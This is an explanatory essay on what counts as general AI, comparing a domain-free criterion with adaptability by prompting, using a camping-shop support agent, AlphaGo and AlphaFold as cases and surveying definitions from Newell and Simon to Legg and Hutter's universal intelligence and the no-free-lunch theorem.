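# Does general AI have to be free of any one domain, or is it enough that prompts can adapt it to many?

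## What are the two criteria, and what are they applied to?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. Companies build many products on a small number of these models, which makes it hard to say what should be called "general AI". Some people call an AI general only if nothing ties it to a single domain, meaning a field of activity with its own knowledge and standards of success, such as chess or airline support. Others only require that people can adapt the underlying model to many domains, even if just by writing instructions for it.

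Suppose a company trains one such model, which is then used in three products. The company offers it as an open chat assistant that anyone can ask about anything. A camping gear shop uses it as a support agent for orders and returns. A software firm uses it to review proposed code changes and comment on mistakes. By contrast, AlphaGo, the program that beat the top Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, takes a position on a Go board and produces a move, and it can't be prompted to do anything else.

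Few people would hesitate to classify AlphaGo or the chat assistant. The support agent is harder to classify because its network can explain tax law and write Python, but the shop's instructions limit it to tents and refunds.

### Model, system and deployment

Part of the trouble is that "AI" can refer to the network or to the product around it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between "model" and "system" ambiguous and inconsistent across them. They propose deliberately narrow definitions. A model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) and its architecture, the exact computation that applies those numbers to an input. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that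 exchanges inputs and outputs with the world, and the configuration that connects the parts.

Sun and colleagues count a component as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters. A small set of weights added by later training counts, but a database of documents does not, and neither does a system prompt, the standing text that a business places before the customer's messages. Filters that screen messages are a "maybe", because some follow fixed rules and others are themselves trained networks.

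On this account, the chat assistant, the support agent and the review tool are three systems that contain the same model. A deployment is a system in use by particular people for a particular purpose, and one system can have several. For example, the shop might put the same agent on its website and in its phone app. As Sun and colleagues point out, companies often sell the bare model together with filters and a system prompt and call the whole package a "model", so someone who calls a model general may mean either the bare model or the package. The difference matters legally because some laws put separate duties on the provider of a model and the provider of a system.

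Tasks also differ from domains. A task is a single job with a way of telling success from failure, such as finding order 4471 and telling the customer when it will arrive. Customer support is the domain that job belongs to. A system can do many tasks within one domain. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts, counts it as general-purpose AI because a wide range of "sufficiently distinct" tasks within one field is enough under the report's definition. Someone who counts domains would have to disagree or split structural biology into several domains. There is no official list of domains, and the count depends on how finely one divides them, so selling tents and selling flights could be one domain or two.

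### Ways of adapting a model

People can put one model to different work in several ways, and some of these cost far more effort than others.

The easiest way to adapt a model to a task is to prompt it. For example, a user can ask a chat assistant to explain a clause in a lease, then to turn the explanation into a polite email to the landlord. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) observed in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* that people with no background in programming or machine learning had already used generative AI in this way for numerous tasks.

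A system prompt takes more thought because its writer has to anticipate future conversations. For *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Such a prompt sets the assistant's identity, its tools, the format of its answers, and when it should refuse or pass a matter on. Their simple classifier assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures and only about 5% to safety policy, which is why they compare the prompts to configuration files. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words, those for coding agents 3,878, and those for narrow or embedded assistants 1,368. These numbers are rough because most of the texts are unverifiable leaks or reconstructions, and the narrow group includes some fragments that vendors add on top of a chat prompt. Still, they show that even open chat assistants have standing instructions,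 often long ones. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the web and mobile apps for the company's Claude models begin every conversation with a system prompt, and updates to that prompt do not reach developers who connect to the model directly.

A business can also supply documents and tools. Software can search the shop's returns policy for passages relevant to a customer's question and add them to the model's input. A tool is ordinary software that the model can trigger by producing text in an agreed format. Once someone has written an order lookup, for example, the model can write a request for order 4471, and the software fetches the record and adds it to the input.

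A purpose-built harness takes more work. The harness is the software that runs the model, usually in a loop, and carries out its actions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what a harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when it may stop. A serious code review tool needs a harness so that the model can open the right files, run the tests and keep track of what it has already checked. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

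Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The shop might train the model on its past support conversations. Unlike everything so far, this alters the weights, so the shop ends up with a changed model as well as a new system.

The last resort is to build a new system. Engineers who wanted to turn AlphaGo into a support agent would have to start again with different data, inputs and outputs.

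The order is only a rule of thumb. A team that rewrites thousands of words of system prompt at each release, as Patsakis and colleagues found some vendors doing, may well work harder than a team that does one light round of fine-tuning. The line is clearer between methods that leave the model's weights unchanged (requests, system prompts, documents, tools, harnesses) and methods that change them. Prompting, in the strict sense, covers only text or other input that goes into the model, including requests, system prompts and pasted documents, but not the code behind a tool or a harness.

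A short invented system prompt for the camping shop shows how little a deployer may have to write:

> You are the support assistant for Fernhill Outdoor, an online shop for tents, boots and rucksacks. Help customers with orders, deliveries, returns and product questions. Look up the order before you say anything about its status. Customers may return unused goods within 30 days. Pass any refund above £100 to a member of staff. Politely decline requests unrelated to the shop. Keep replies under 120 words.

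For every reply, the model processes this text together with the customer's message that follows it, which makes replies about rucksacks far more likely than replies about tax. The text also supplies facts, such as the 30-day limit, that the model could not have learned in training.

Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the same file of numbers can serve the shop, the software firm and the chat assistant at the same time. The model keeps whatever abilities it had with Python or contract law, and if the shop deletes its prompt, nothing of it remains in the model. *Symphony-Coord* (2026), for example, gives one fixed model, DeepSeek-V3, five system prompts and treats the results as five separate agents with different duties, though they differ only in their prompts.

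### The two criteria

With those terms in place, the criteria read as follows.

- **Domain-nonspecificity:** an AI is general only if nothing ties it to a single domain.
- **Promptable generality:** an AI is general if people can adapt it to many domains by prompting alone, with its weights unchanged.

"Adapt" has to mean that the prompted model does competent work by the standards of the domain, because a prompt can make almost any chat model sound like a surgeon.

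The two sentences have different logical forms. "Only if" makes domain-nonspecificity a requirement, so whatever fails it is not general, though passing might not be enough. "If" makes promptable generality sufficient, so whatever passes it is general, though there might be other ways to qualify. A person could consistently accept both, provided that nothing people can prompt into many domains is also tied to one. A system can also be domain-nonspecific without being promptable into many domains. For example, a program trained to play Go and read X-rays, which accepts only boards and X-ray images, isn't tied to a single domain, but nobody could prompt it into a third.

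Whether the criteria collide over the support agent depends on what "ties" means, and there are at least three things it could mean.

An AI could be domain-nonspecific in purpose, meaning that the people who make or deploy it do not intend it for one domain. The evidence for what they intend is in design documents, contracts and advertising, and can't be found by testing the AI.

Generality could be a matter of ability, meaning that the AI can do competent work in more than one domain under suitable conditions, whatever it was built for. Testers check this by giving it tasks from different domains and helping it do its best.

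Or generality could depend on what the AI does where people use it. The test is to send it ordinary requests from many domains and record which it handles and which it refuses.

If being free of any one domain is a matter of ability, that criterion is close to promptable generality. A model that people can prompt into competent work in twenty domains has ability in twenty domains, at least under the right prompts. Whether the prompt creates that ability or draws on one the model already has is a separate dispute. The two criteria conflict seriously when they are applied to a model's purpose and behaviour.

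The definition of promptable generality leaves open who writes the prompts. If a person writes them, the strictest version requires that an ordinary user can adapt the system in plain language, without special skill. A weaker version allows an engineer time to draft, test and fix a long system prompt. In a third version, a person writes only the goal and the system produces its own instructions. This already happens in part. Anthropic describes arrangements in which one instance of Claude directs several others, sending them instructions much as a business or a user would. *MemoHarness* (2026) goes beyond prompting, with a harness that adapts itself to each case using stored experience from earlier attempts.

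### Judging the support agent

The camping shop's agent gets different verdicts depending on the reading, and depending on whether one judges the agent or the model inside it.

| Criterion and reading | The model | The support agent as a system |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-nonspecific in purpose | Passes | Fails |
| Domain-nonspecific in ability | Passes | Depends on whether testers may change the instructions |
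| Domain-nonspecific in behaviour | Passes, taking its deployments together | Fails, as long as the instructions hold |
| Promptable by an ordinary user | Passes | Fails, as long as the instructions hold |
| Promptable by an engineer | Passes | Passes, if the agent stays the same system after the edit |
| Promptable by the system itself | Only inside a suitable harness | Fails, unless the harness lets it rewrite its instructions |

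Some of these entries need justification. Under the ability reading, testers are supposed to provide suitable conditions, and the obvious way to test whether the agent can review code is to remove the line in its prompt that tells it to decline. But then they are testing the model, or at least a different system. If they must leave the prompt in place, the result depends on how well the prompt withstands a determined customer's attempts to get around it.

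The behaviour reading has the opposite problem, since it fits systems well but models badly. A bare model has no interface or users, so it does nothing until somebody builds a system around it. We can credit it only with the behaviour of its deployments, which deal with subjects as different as boots and bug reports.

The shop's customers also write prompts, but these carry less weight than the shop's own. Anthropic says it wants Claude to trust the businesses that deploy it more than their users, within limits Anthropic sets, and to follow a restriction that plausibly has a legitimate reason even when the business gives none. Its example is an airline whose system prompt forbids discussing current weather. A customer who asks Fernhill's agent to check some Python should therefore get a polite refusal, while the same person making the same request to the chat assistant should get a code review.

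In the engineer's row, an engineer at the shop could replace the system prompt in an afternoon and have a passable French tutor. Whether the agent passes depends on whether the tutor is still the same agent. If the system prompt is part of what makes the agent the system it is, the engineer has built a second system from the same model. If the prompt is more like a setting, the agent itself has moved to a new domain and passes.

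One way to avoid all this is to classify a system by the model it is built on. The *International AI Safety Report* counts a model as general-purpose even after someone has adapted it to a narrower set of tasks, and it counts any system built on such a model as general-purpose too. By that rule the camping shop's agent qualifies, and so would an agent on the same model whose instructions only let it give out the opening hours.

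## What do the main definitions of general AI require?

Classifying a system by the model inside it is a fairly recent idea, but researchers had already spent decades calling programs general or criticizing them for not being general. Their definitions differ on two points that determine whether the support agent counts as general AI. One is whether an AI is still general if a person has to reconfigure it for each new kind of work. The other is whether the label applies to the trained model or to the product built from it. Most of these writers don't address either point directly, because they wrote before one network could serve as both a chat assistant and a support agent, so a reader has to infer some of their answers from the wording.

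### Programs that people could instruct

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described their General Problem Solver in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1959). Every problem it worked on had the same form, with a starting object, a target object and operators that turn one object into another. In a logic problem, the objects are formulas and the operators are rules of inference. In the puzzle where three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river, the objects are the possible arrangements of people and boat, and the operators are crossings.

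The program compared the current object with the target, selected a difference between them and used a table to find an operator that tends to reduce that kind of difference. If the operator couldn't be applied to the current object, the program first worked on the smaller goal of changing the object so that it could. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis.

This procedure stayed the same from one problem to the next. To move from logic to the river puzzle, a person wrote out new objects, new operators and a new table of differences. George Ernst and Newell had the program solve eleven kinds of problem this way, including the Tower of Hanoi and symbolic integration, and reported the results in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969). The program was therefore general because people could reconfigure it. As with a language model and its system prompt, a fixed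 part did the work and a person described the job. But the person had to write the description in the program's notation and already know which differences mattered, and working that out was often a good part of solving the problem.

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed the advice taker, a program meant to be easier to instruct. It would store facts as sentences in a formal language and draw conclusions from them. In his example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program has sentences about where the man and his car are and which places he can reach on foot or by car. From these it should conclude that he must walk to the car and then drive.

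McCarthy mainly hoped that the program's behaviour would be "improvable merely by making statements to it". The person making them would need to know little or nothing about how the program worked or what it already knew. For example, if the car was at the repair shop, someone would only have to tell the program.

McCarthy's advice taker is very close to the most demanding version of promptable generality, where an ordinary user does the adapting. McCarthy allowed people to tell the program as much as they liked, but they weren't supposed to rewrite it. Unlike a chat model with its prompts, the advice taker would keep each statement permanently.

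McCarthy returned to the subject in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), which grew out of his 1971 Turing Award lecture. He described two symptoms of the lack of generality in AI programs. A small addition to what a program was meant to do often forced programmers to rewrite it, starting with the data structures, and nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. McCarthy credited the General Problem Solver as the first system to separate the handling of goals from the particular domain, but he thought it had failed as a general problem solver because most problems don't consist of turning one expression into another by fixed rules.

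McCarthy also explained why telling a program things is harder than it looks. Any sentence a person writes for the program holds only in some context, and a critic can usually invent a wider context where it fails. His example was "The book is on the table", where a critic might ask how much gravity a spacecraft needs before a book in it can be "on" anything. The owner of the camping shop has a milder version of this problem when a customer asks whether a tent that she pitched once in her living room counts as unused.

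None of these early papers distinguishes a model from a system. Each describes a single program and doesn't address what to call a restricted copy of it.

### Adapting without help

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, was much stricter about human help. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), he described narrow AI as systems that show intelligent behaviour in specific contexts. If the context or the desired behaviour changes even slightly, a person generally has to reprogram or reconfigure the system for it to keep its level of intelligence. He pointed out that humans adapt themselves to new goals and circumstances, carrying over what they learned elsewhere.

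The answer depends mostly on what the word "reconfigure" covers. If it covers editing a system prompt, the camping shop's agent is narrow, because somebody has to rewrite its instructions when the shop starts renting out bicycles. The open chat assistant comes closer to being general, because a user can get help with a lease and then a sonnet without anybody changing the assistant's settings.

It is more reasonable to count a user's request as reconfiguration when it supplies the method than when it only states what is wanted. If every request counted, nearly every human employee would be narrow too, because managers tell employees what to do. A colleague who can take on bicycle rentals after hearing that the shop now offers them has adapted herself, but one who needs a page of rules for every new product has mostly relied on whoever wrote the rules. Goertzel didn't draw this distinction,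 since he was writing years before chat models, but his contrast between narrow systems and humans makes little sense without it.

He also wrote about systems as they run. A narrow product doesn't escape his description because its parts could make a broader one.

Other proposals emphasize breadth or learning. The broadest is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes as an agent's expected performance across all computable tasks. A 2026 proposal would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". François Chollet focused on learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defining a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks".

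Chollet's reason was that people can buy skill. With unlimited training data, or enough knowledge built in by its designers, a program can become very good at any number of tasks and still be unable to cope with a new one. He therefore adjusted for both. In simplified form, his measure is:

> intelligence = average, over the tasks in scope, of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

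Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had at the start. Experience is the information it receives about the task while learning, and generalisation difficulty measures how far the test situations go beyond that information. The full formula also weights tasks differently and averages over different courses of training. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at handling customer returns, one after learning from 50 past conversations and the other from 50,000. The first is more intelligent by this measure.

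Chollet's definition allows humans to reconfigure a system, but the measure has to count the information they supply against the system's score. If the shop's prompt sets out the returns procedure step by step, it contains information that the system would otherwise have had to find for itself, so that information belongs in the denominator. A prompt that says only that customers may want to return things would lower the score much less. Chollet also wanted to know whether a system can handle situations that its developer hadn't foreseen, and a pass is weaker evidence of this if an engineer kept revising the prompt until the system succeeded. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of benchmarks that grew out of his paper, gives the player no written instructions.

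Chollet's measure doesn't apply neatly to either a model or a deployed system. He treated skill as the output of intelligence, and a finished support agent, with its fixed weights and instructions, is largely such an output. The measure applies to whatever turned a general model into a competent agent, which includes the model's ability to pick up a job from a few lines of text and may include the engineer.

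He didn't require general AI to be free of every domain, either. He thought intelligence always has a scope, and that researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence, with both starting from similar knowledge. A system could therefore do well on his measure over board games alone, but he would have no reason to call it general.

### Breadth at a level of performance

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind went back to measuring performance in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They defined generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" and rated performance separately. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Virtuoso" system reaches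 the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

Each level comes in a narrow and a general version. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaGo as Virtuoso Narrow AI and an earlier version of AlphaFold as Superhuman Narrow AI. They rated chatbots such as ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, a rating that covers only the models of 2023.

Breadth here means handling a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. So a system that could do twenty jobs only because people had written detailed instructions for each would not have shown that it can learn new skills.

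One of the paper's six principles is to judge a system by its potential, not by whether it has been deployed. A system qualifies if it can demonstrably do the required tasks at the required level, even if nobody uses it for them. Morris and colleagues argued that requiring deployment would bring in legal and social obstacles unrelated to what the system can do. On this principle, when the camping shop's agent refuses customers' Python questions, that shows only that the shop doesn't want to pay for them, not that the AI is narrow.

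Morris and colleagues considered the image generator DALL-E 2 an expert-level narrow system in theory, since it could make better pictures than most people can draw. In practice, they thought it might only be competent, because most users couldn't write the prompts that brought out its best work, and skilled prompt writers were selling theirs online. If potential is what counts, the higher rating is right. Their definition therefore rates a model by what a skilled prompter can get from it, which fits the engineer's version of promptable generality.

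*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by a group that includes Google researchers, calls these levels "a first step" and proposes measuring cognitive abilities instead.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, built on Morris's idea that generality comes in degrees but put more weight on where and how people use a system. Atoosa Kasirzadeh is at Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel is at Google DeepMind, and they wanted profiles of AI agents that regulators could use. They rated agents on autonomy, on efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), on goal complexity and on generality. The generality scale has six grades:

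- G.0: no ability to perform a task in any domain.
- G.1: mastery of one specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to close relatives.
- G.2: mastery of a closely related set of tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: successful work in different task domains that call on different cognitive abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4: successful work in the majority of human cognitive task domains.
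- G.5: the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded AlphaGo G.1 for generality. Waymo's self-driving car got G.2 because driving combines tasks such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both got G.3, although Claude ranked one grade higher on each of the other three dimensions. Because these are different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of tools. It does suggest that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel saw the power to act on the world as separate from generality.

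These are the pair's own judgements, not based on a test, and the steps on the scale are wide. Most of the argument over general AI today is about the range between G.3 and G.5.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's remark about deployment matters more for the support agent. They call agent profiles dynamic, meaning that a change in tools, architecture or deployment can substantially change the profile even when the underlying model stays the same. They didn't rate a support agent, but on their approach one model could plausibly be rated G.3 as an open assistant and G.2 under the camping shop's instructions. On the principle in *Levels of AGI*, by contrast, the shop's restrictions would make no difference.

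Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's approach again raises the problem of the shop's agent that becomes a French tutor overnight. They ask, "When does one agent become a different agent?" They also ask when an agent's profile should be revised, and call the matter important but complicated.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which sorts human cognitive abilities into a hierarchy based on a century of test results. The paper selects ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual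 processing, auditory processing and speed.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but only 4 out of 10 for working memory. Both models got 0 for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to learn something from recent experience and remember it. Each ability counts for a fixed share of the total score, so a system that can't store new memories can't score above 90%. The scores are from October 2025, and companies have released stronger models since.

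Hendrycks and colleagues use "cognitive domains" to mean the ten abilities, rather than fields of work such as airline support or code review. They deliberately left out specialised know-how of the kind employers pay for, so a system could in principle reach 100% and know nothing about airline tickets. A well-educated adult could know just as little on her first morning at an airline, and her new colleagues would expect to explain the fare rules to her. So the human standard already assumes that somebody will give instructions.

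It also assumes that she will remember them. One skill under long-term memory storage is to associate a rule or correction with a particular setting and then apply it "consistently and unprompted over time". The camping shop's model doesn't need this skill to give customers correct answers, because the software sends it the system prompt with the 30-day returns rule again with every message. The model hasn't learned the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues were wary of broad tests that an AI can pass through "compensatory strategies", and a standing prompt seems to be one. But they didn't rule out long instructions during testing. Their definition specifies tasks and leaves the method of testing to the tester.

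They applied the definition to AI systems more than to model weights alone. GPT-5, for instance, answered in "Auto" mode, a product setting that adjusts the amount of reasoning to the question.

### The two International AI Safety Reports

General-purpose AI has a less demanding definition than AGI. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warns against confusing the two and notes that several existing systems count as general-purpose. Its glossary defines AGI as a potential future AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

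The 2025 introduction is clearest on human reconfiguration. It counts a model as general-purpose if the model can perform a wide variety of tasks or if people can adapt it to do so. The ways it lists to adapt a model are fine-tuning, prompting it in specific ways and building it into a larger system. A model that became versatile only after an engineer spent a month on prompts would qualify. So would a model that needed further training, which promptable generality does not allow.

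The same report's glossary defines general-purpose AI differently, as systems "designed to perform a wide range of tasks across various domains". This definition depends on the designer's purpose and requires more than one domain. AlphaFold 3 meets the introduction's definition, which allows distinct tasks within one field, but it's hard to see how it meets the glossary's.

The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defines general-purpose AI by its versatility and contrasts it with AI "specialised for one specific function or domain". The 2025 glossary contrasted it only with AI specialised for one function. Read literally, the added words "or domain" would exclude a model that works only on structural biology.

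The writers didn't apply it that way. Their table of general-purpose AI lists AlphaFold 3 under predictors of biomolecular structures, and a note explains that such models qualify because people can adapt them for a variety of tasks. A model trained to predict protein structures can also help to predict, for example, how proteins interact or where small molecules will bind, but these tasks are all within biology. The 2026 glossary, meanwhile, defines AI-enabled biological tools as *specialised* models.

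The headline definition became stricter, but the membership of the category stayed roughly the same. The argument for including structural biology in 2025 was that its tasks are distinct enough, and in 2026 it was that people can adapt the model. Neither argument shows that AlphaFold 3 is free of its domain, but that isn't required if adaptability across tasks is enough.

The 2026 edition is less clear about products built on a general model. The 2025 rule, that a system is general-purpose if its model is, doesn't reappear in the new introduction, the section that explains general-purpose AI or the glossary. The new edition mentions a bespoke customer service chatbot that one company builds on another's general-purpose system, but only to illustrate deployment, without classifying the chatbot. Its table lists Claude Code, a product for programmers, among general-purpose AI agents, which suggests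 that a focus on one line of work doesn't disqualify a system. But Claude Code can do many more things with a computer than the shop's agent, which has an order lookup and a refund limit.

The EU's AI Act has a definition of its own for general-purpose models, with legal duties attached.

### Verdicts on four systems

Someone who wanted to call a product AGI could choose whichever of these definitions it meets. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. *Levels of AGI*, the psychometric definition and Chollet's did not, and the claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera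 Briones alone chose the definitions and did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement more than it measures it.

The analysis also identifies assumptions that such claims tend to leave unstated, including the conditions of access and effort under which the AI is supposed to beat people. Prompting is one of those conditions. If a definition doesn't specify who may write the instructions, or how long they may spend on them, the tester decides whether the support agent counts as general AI.

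The table below applies each definition to AlphaGo, the open chat assistant, the camping shop's support agent and a structural biology model such as AlphaFold 3. A dagger (†) marks a verdict inferred from the definition's wording. The other verdicts are the writers' own, though some are for a closely related system, which the entry names. All the definitions exclude AlphaGo, and their verdicts differ most on the support agent.

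| Definition | AlphaGo | Open assistant | Support agent | Structural biology model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) | Not general† | General† | General, if someone may rewrite the description of its job† | Not general† |
| McCarthy's advice taker (1959) | Fails† | Passes, until the conversation ends† | Passes only if the shop does the telling† | Fails† |
| Goertzel (2014) | Narrow† | Not narrow, unless a request counts as reconfiguration† | Narrow† | Narrow† |
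| *On the Measure of Intelligence* | Very low over human tasks† | Depends on how little it needs to learn a new task† | As its model, minus what the prompt supplies† | Very low over human tasks† |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | Virtuoso Narrow AI | Emerging AGI (chatbots of 2023) | Emerging AGI, judged by potential† | Superhuman Narrow AI (an earlier AlphaFold) |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | G.1 | G.3 (ChatGPT-3.5) | G.2† | G.2† |
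| Hendrycks and colleagues | Near 0%† | 57% (GPT-5) | Below its model's score, if the instructions stay in place† | Near 0%† |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Narrow† | General-purpose | General-purpose† | General-purpose |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Narrow† | General-purpose | Unclear† | General-purpose |

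## Is any system free of ties to a domain?

AlphaGo is plainly tied to Go, but it is harder to find a system with no ties to any domain. If being tied is a matter of ability, such a system would have to do competent work in every domain, including those nobody has invented yet. No person could do that, so either humans are not general intelligences or the criterion needs a limit.

### A score over every possible environment

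The most serious attempt to define intelligence without tying it to a domain is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They looked for a measure that would work for humans, dogs, robots and chatbots alike, and defined intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They pointed out that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still play well, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

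To make this exact, they described an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Rewards replace instructions because a dog or a simple program can't follow an explanation of the task. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will eventually change its guess.

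The measure adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

- **π** (pi) is the agent, meaning the rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, meaning the rule that sets the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1.
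- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts 1,024 times less.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter couldn't weight them all equally. They chose to favour simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test is supposed to continue with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence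 to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

This formula covers chess, airline support, code review and endless environments that no human would ever care about, without listing any domains. It is about as close as anyone has come to measuring ability that isn't specific to a domain.

Even so, no agent can earn the maximum reward in every environment. For example, the first move could fix the reward forever, with left earning the maximum and right earning nothing in one environment, and the reverse in another. Whichever way an agent goes first, it earns nothing in one of them, because it can learn which one it is in only after that move.

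Nobody can calculate the score, either. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require running all the shorter programs to see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a program could approach the true value, but nobody would know how close it was.

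A deeper problem is that the score depends on the choice of reference machine, which the formula doesn't show. The reference machine is the idealised computer that runs the programs, and like the choice of programming language, it affects the length of the shortest program. A chess environment might take a few bits on a machine with a built-in command for chess, but thousands on another.

For many purposes, the choice of machine doesn't matter. A translator program can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, and its length doesn't depend on the program it translates, so the complexities measured on any two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits. But here an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity. If the fixed number is 100 bits, an environment can get 2^100 times as much weight on one machine as on another.

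In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort the measure, which Hutter had helped define eight years earlier. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, they constructed an environment that behaves normally as long as the player does exactly what that agent would do, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then picked a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it dominates the total score. On a machine chosen this way, an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as one likes.

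Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but a version of AIXI built for a badly chosen machine can score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that the scores are "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one except to make a point, but they had no good test for a natural machine. One proposal was to require a short translator to some standard machine, but someone must still decide which machine is standard. The practical lesson is milder than the proof. A reference machine with chess built in favours chess players, and one with tax law built in favours accountants. Choosing the machine therefore means choosing which domains matter most, and the formula doesn't determine that choice.

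### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Another argument against strict domain-nonspecificity comes from learning theory and is known as "no free lunch". David Wolpert proved several versions of it in the 1990s. A very small example can show the idea.

Suppose the camping shop sells a tent and a rucksack, each either waterproof or not, which gives four possibilities. A learning program is told whether the tent is waterproof and has to predict whether the rucksack is. The table compares three such programs. "Same" predicts that the rucksack matches the tent, "opposite" predicts that it doesn't, and "always yes" predicts that the rucksack is waterproof whether or not the tent is.

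| Tent | Rucksack | "Same" | "Opposite" | "Always yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not waterproof | Not waterproof | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Not waterproof | Waterproof | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Waterproof | Not waterproof | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Waterproof | Waterproof | Right | Wrong | Right |

Each program is right in two of the four cases. Any other program would be too, because once it has the answer for the tent, two possibilities remain, and they disagree about the rucksack, so its guess is right in one and wrong in the other. The general theorem extends this to any number of inputs. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling them, every learner performs at chance on the inputs it hasn't seen.

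*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies the weak point in the argument, which people often accept, that no general-purpose learner can exist and that researchers should build a separate one for each domain. The average behind this argument treats all four possibilities as equally likely. This assumes that what we have seen is no evidence about what we haven't, and if that were true, experience would be useless to people as well.

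Now suppose that the shop buys both products from one manufacturer, which tends to make either all its products waterproof or none of them. Let the first and last rows of the table have a probability of 40% each and the middle two 10% each. "Same" is now right 80% of the time, "always yes" 50% and "opposite" 20%. Each figure comes from multiplying each row's probability by 1 if the learner is right there and by 0 if it is wrong, then adding the results. A formula of this kind is central to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). How well a learner generalises depends on how well its assumptions match the problems the world contains.

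*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. Most possible data have no pattern. Of all bit strings of a given length, for example, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over patternless problems, which nobody needs to solve or could solve. On data with simple patterns, a learner that prefers simple answers has an advantage.

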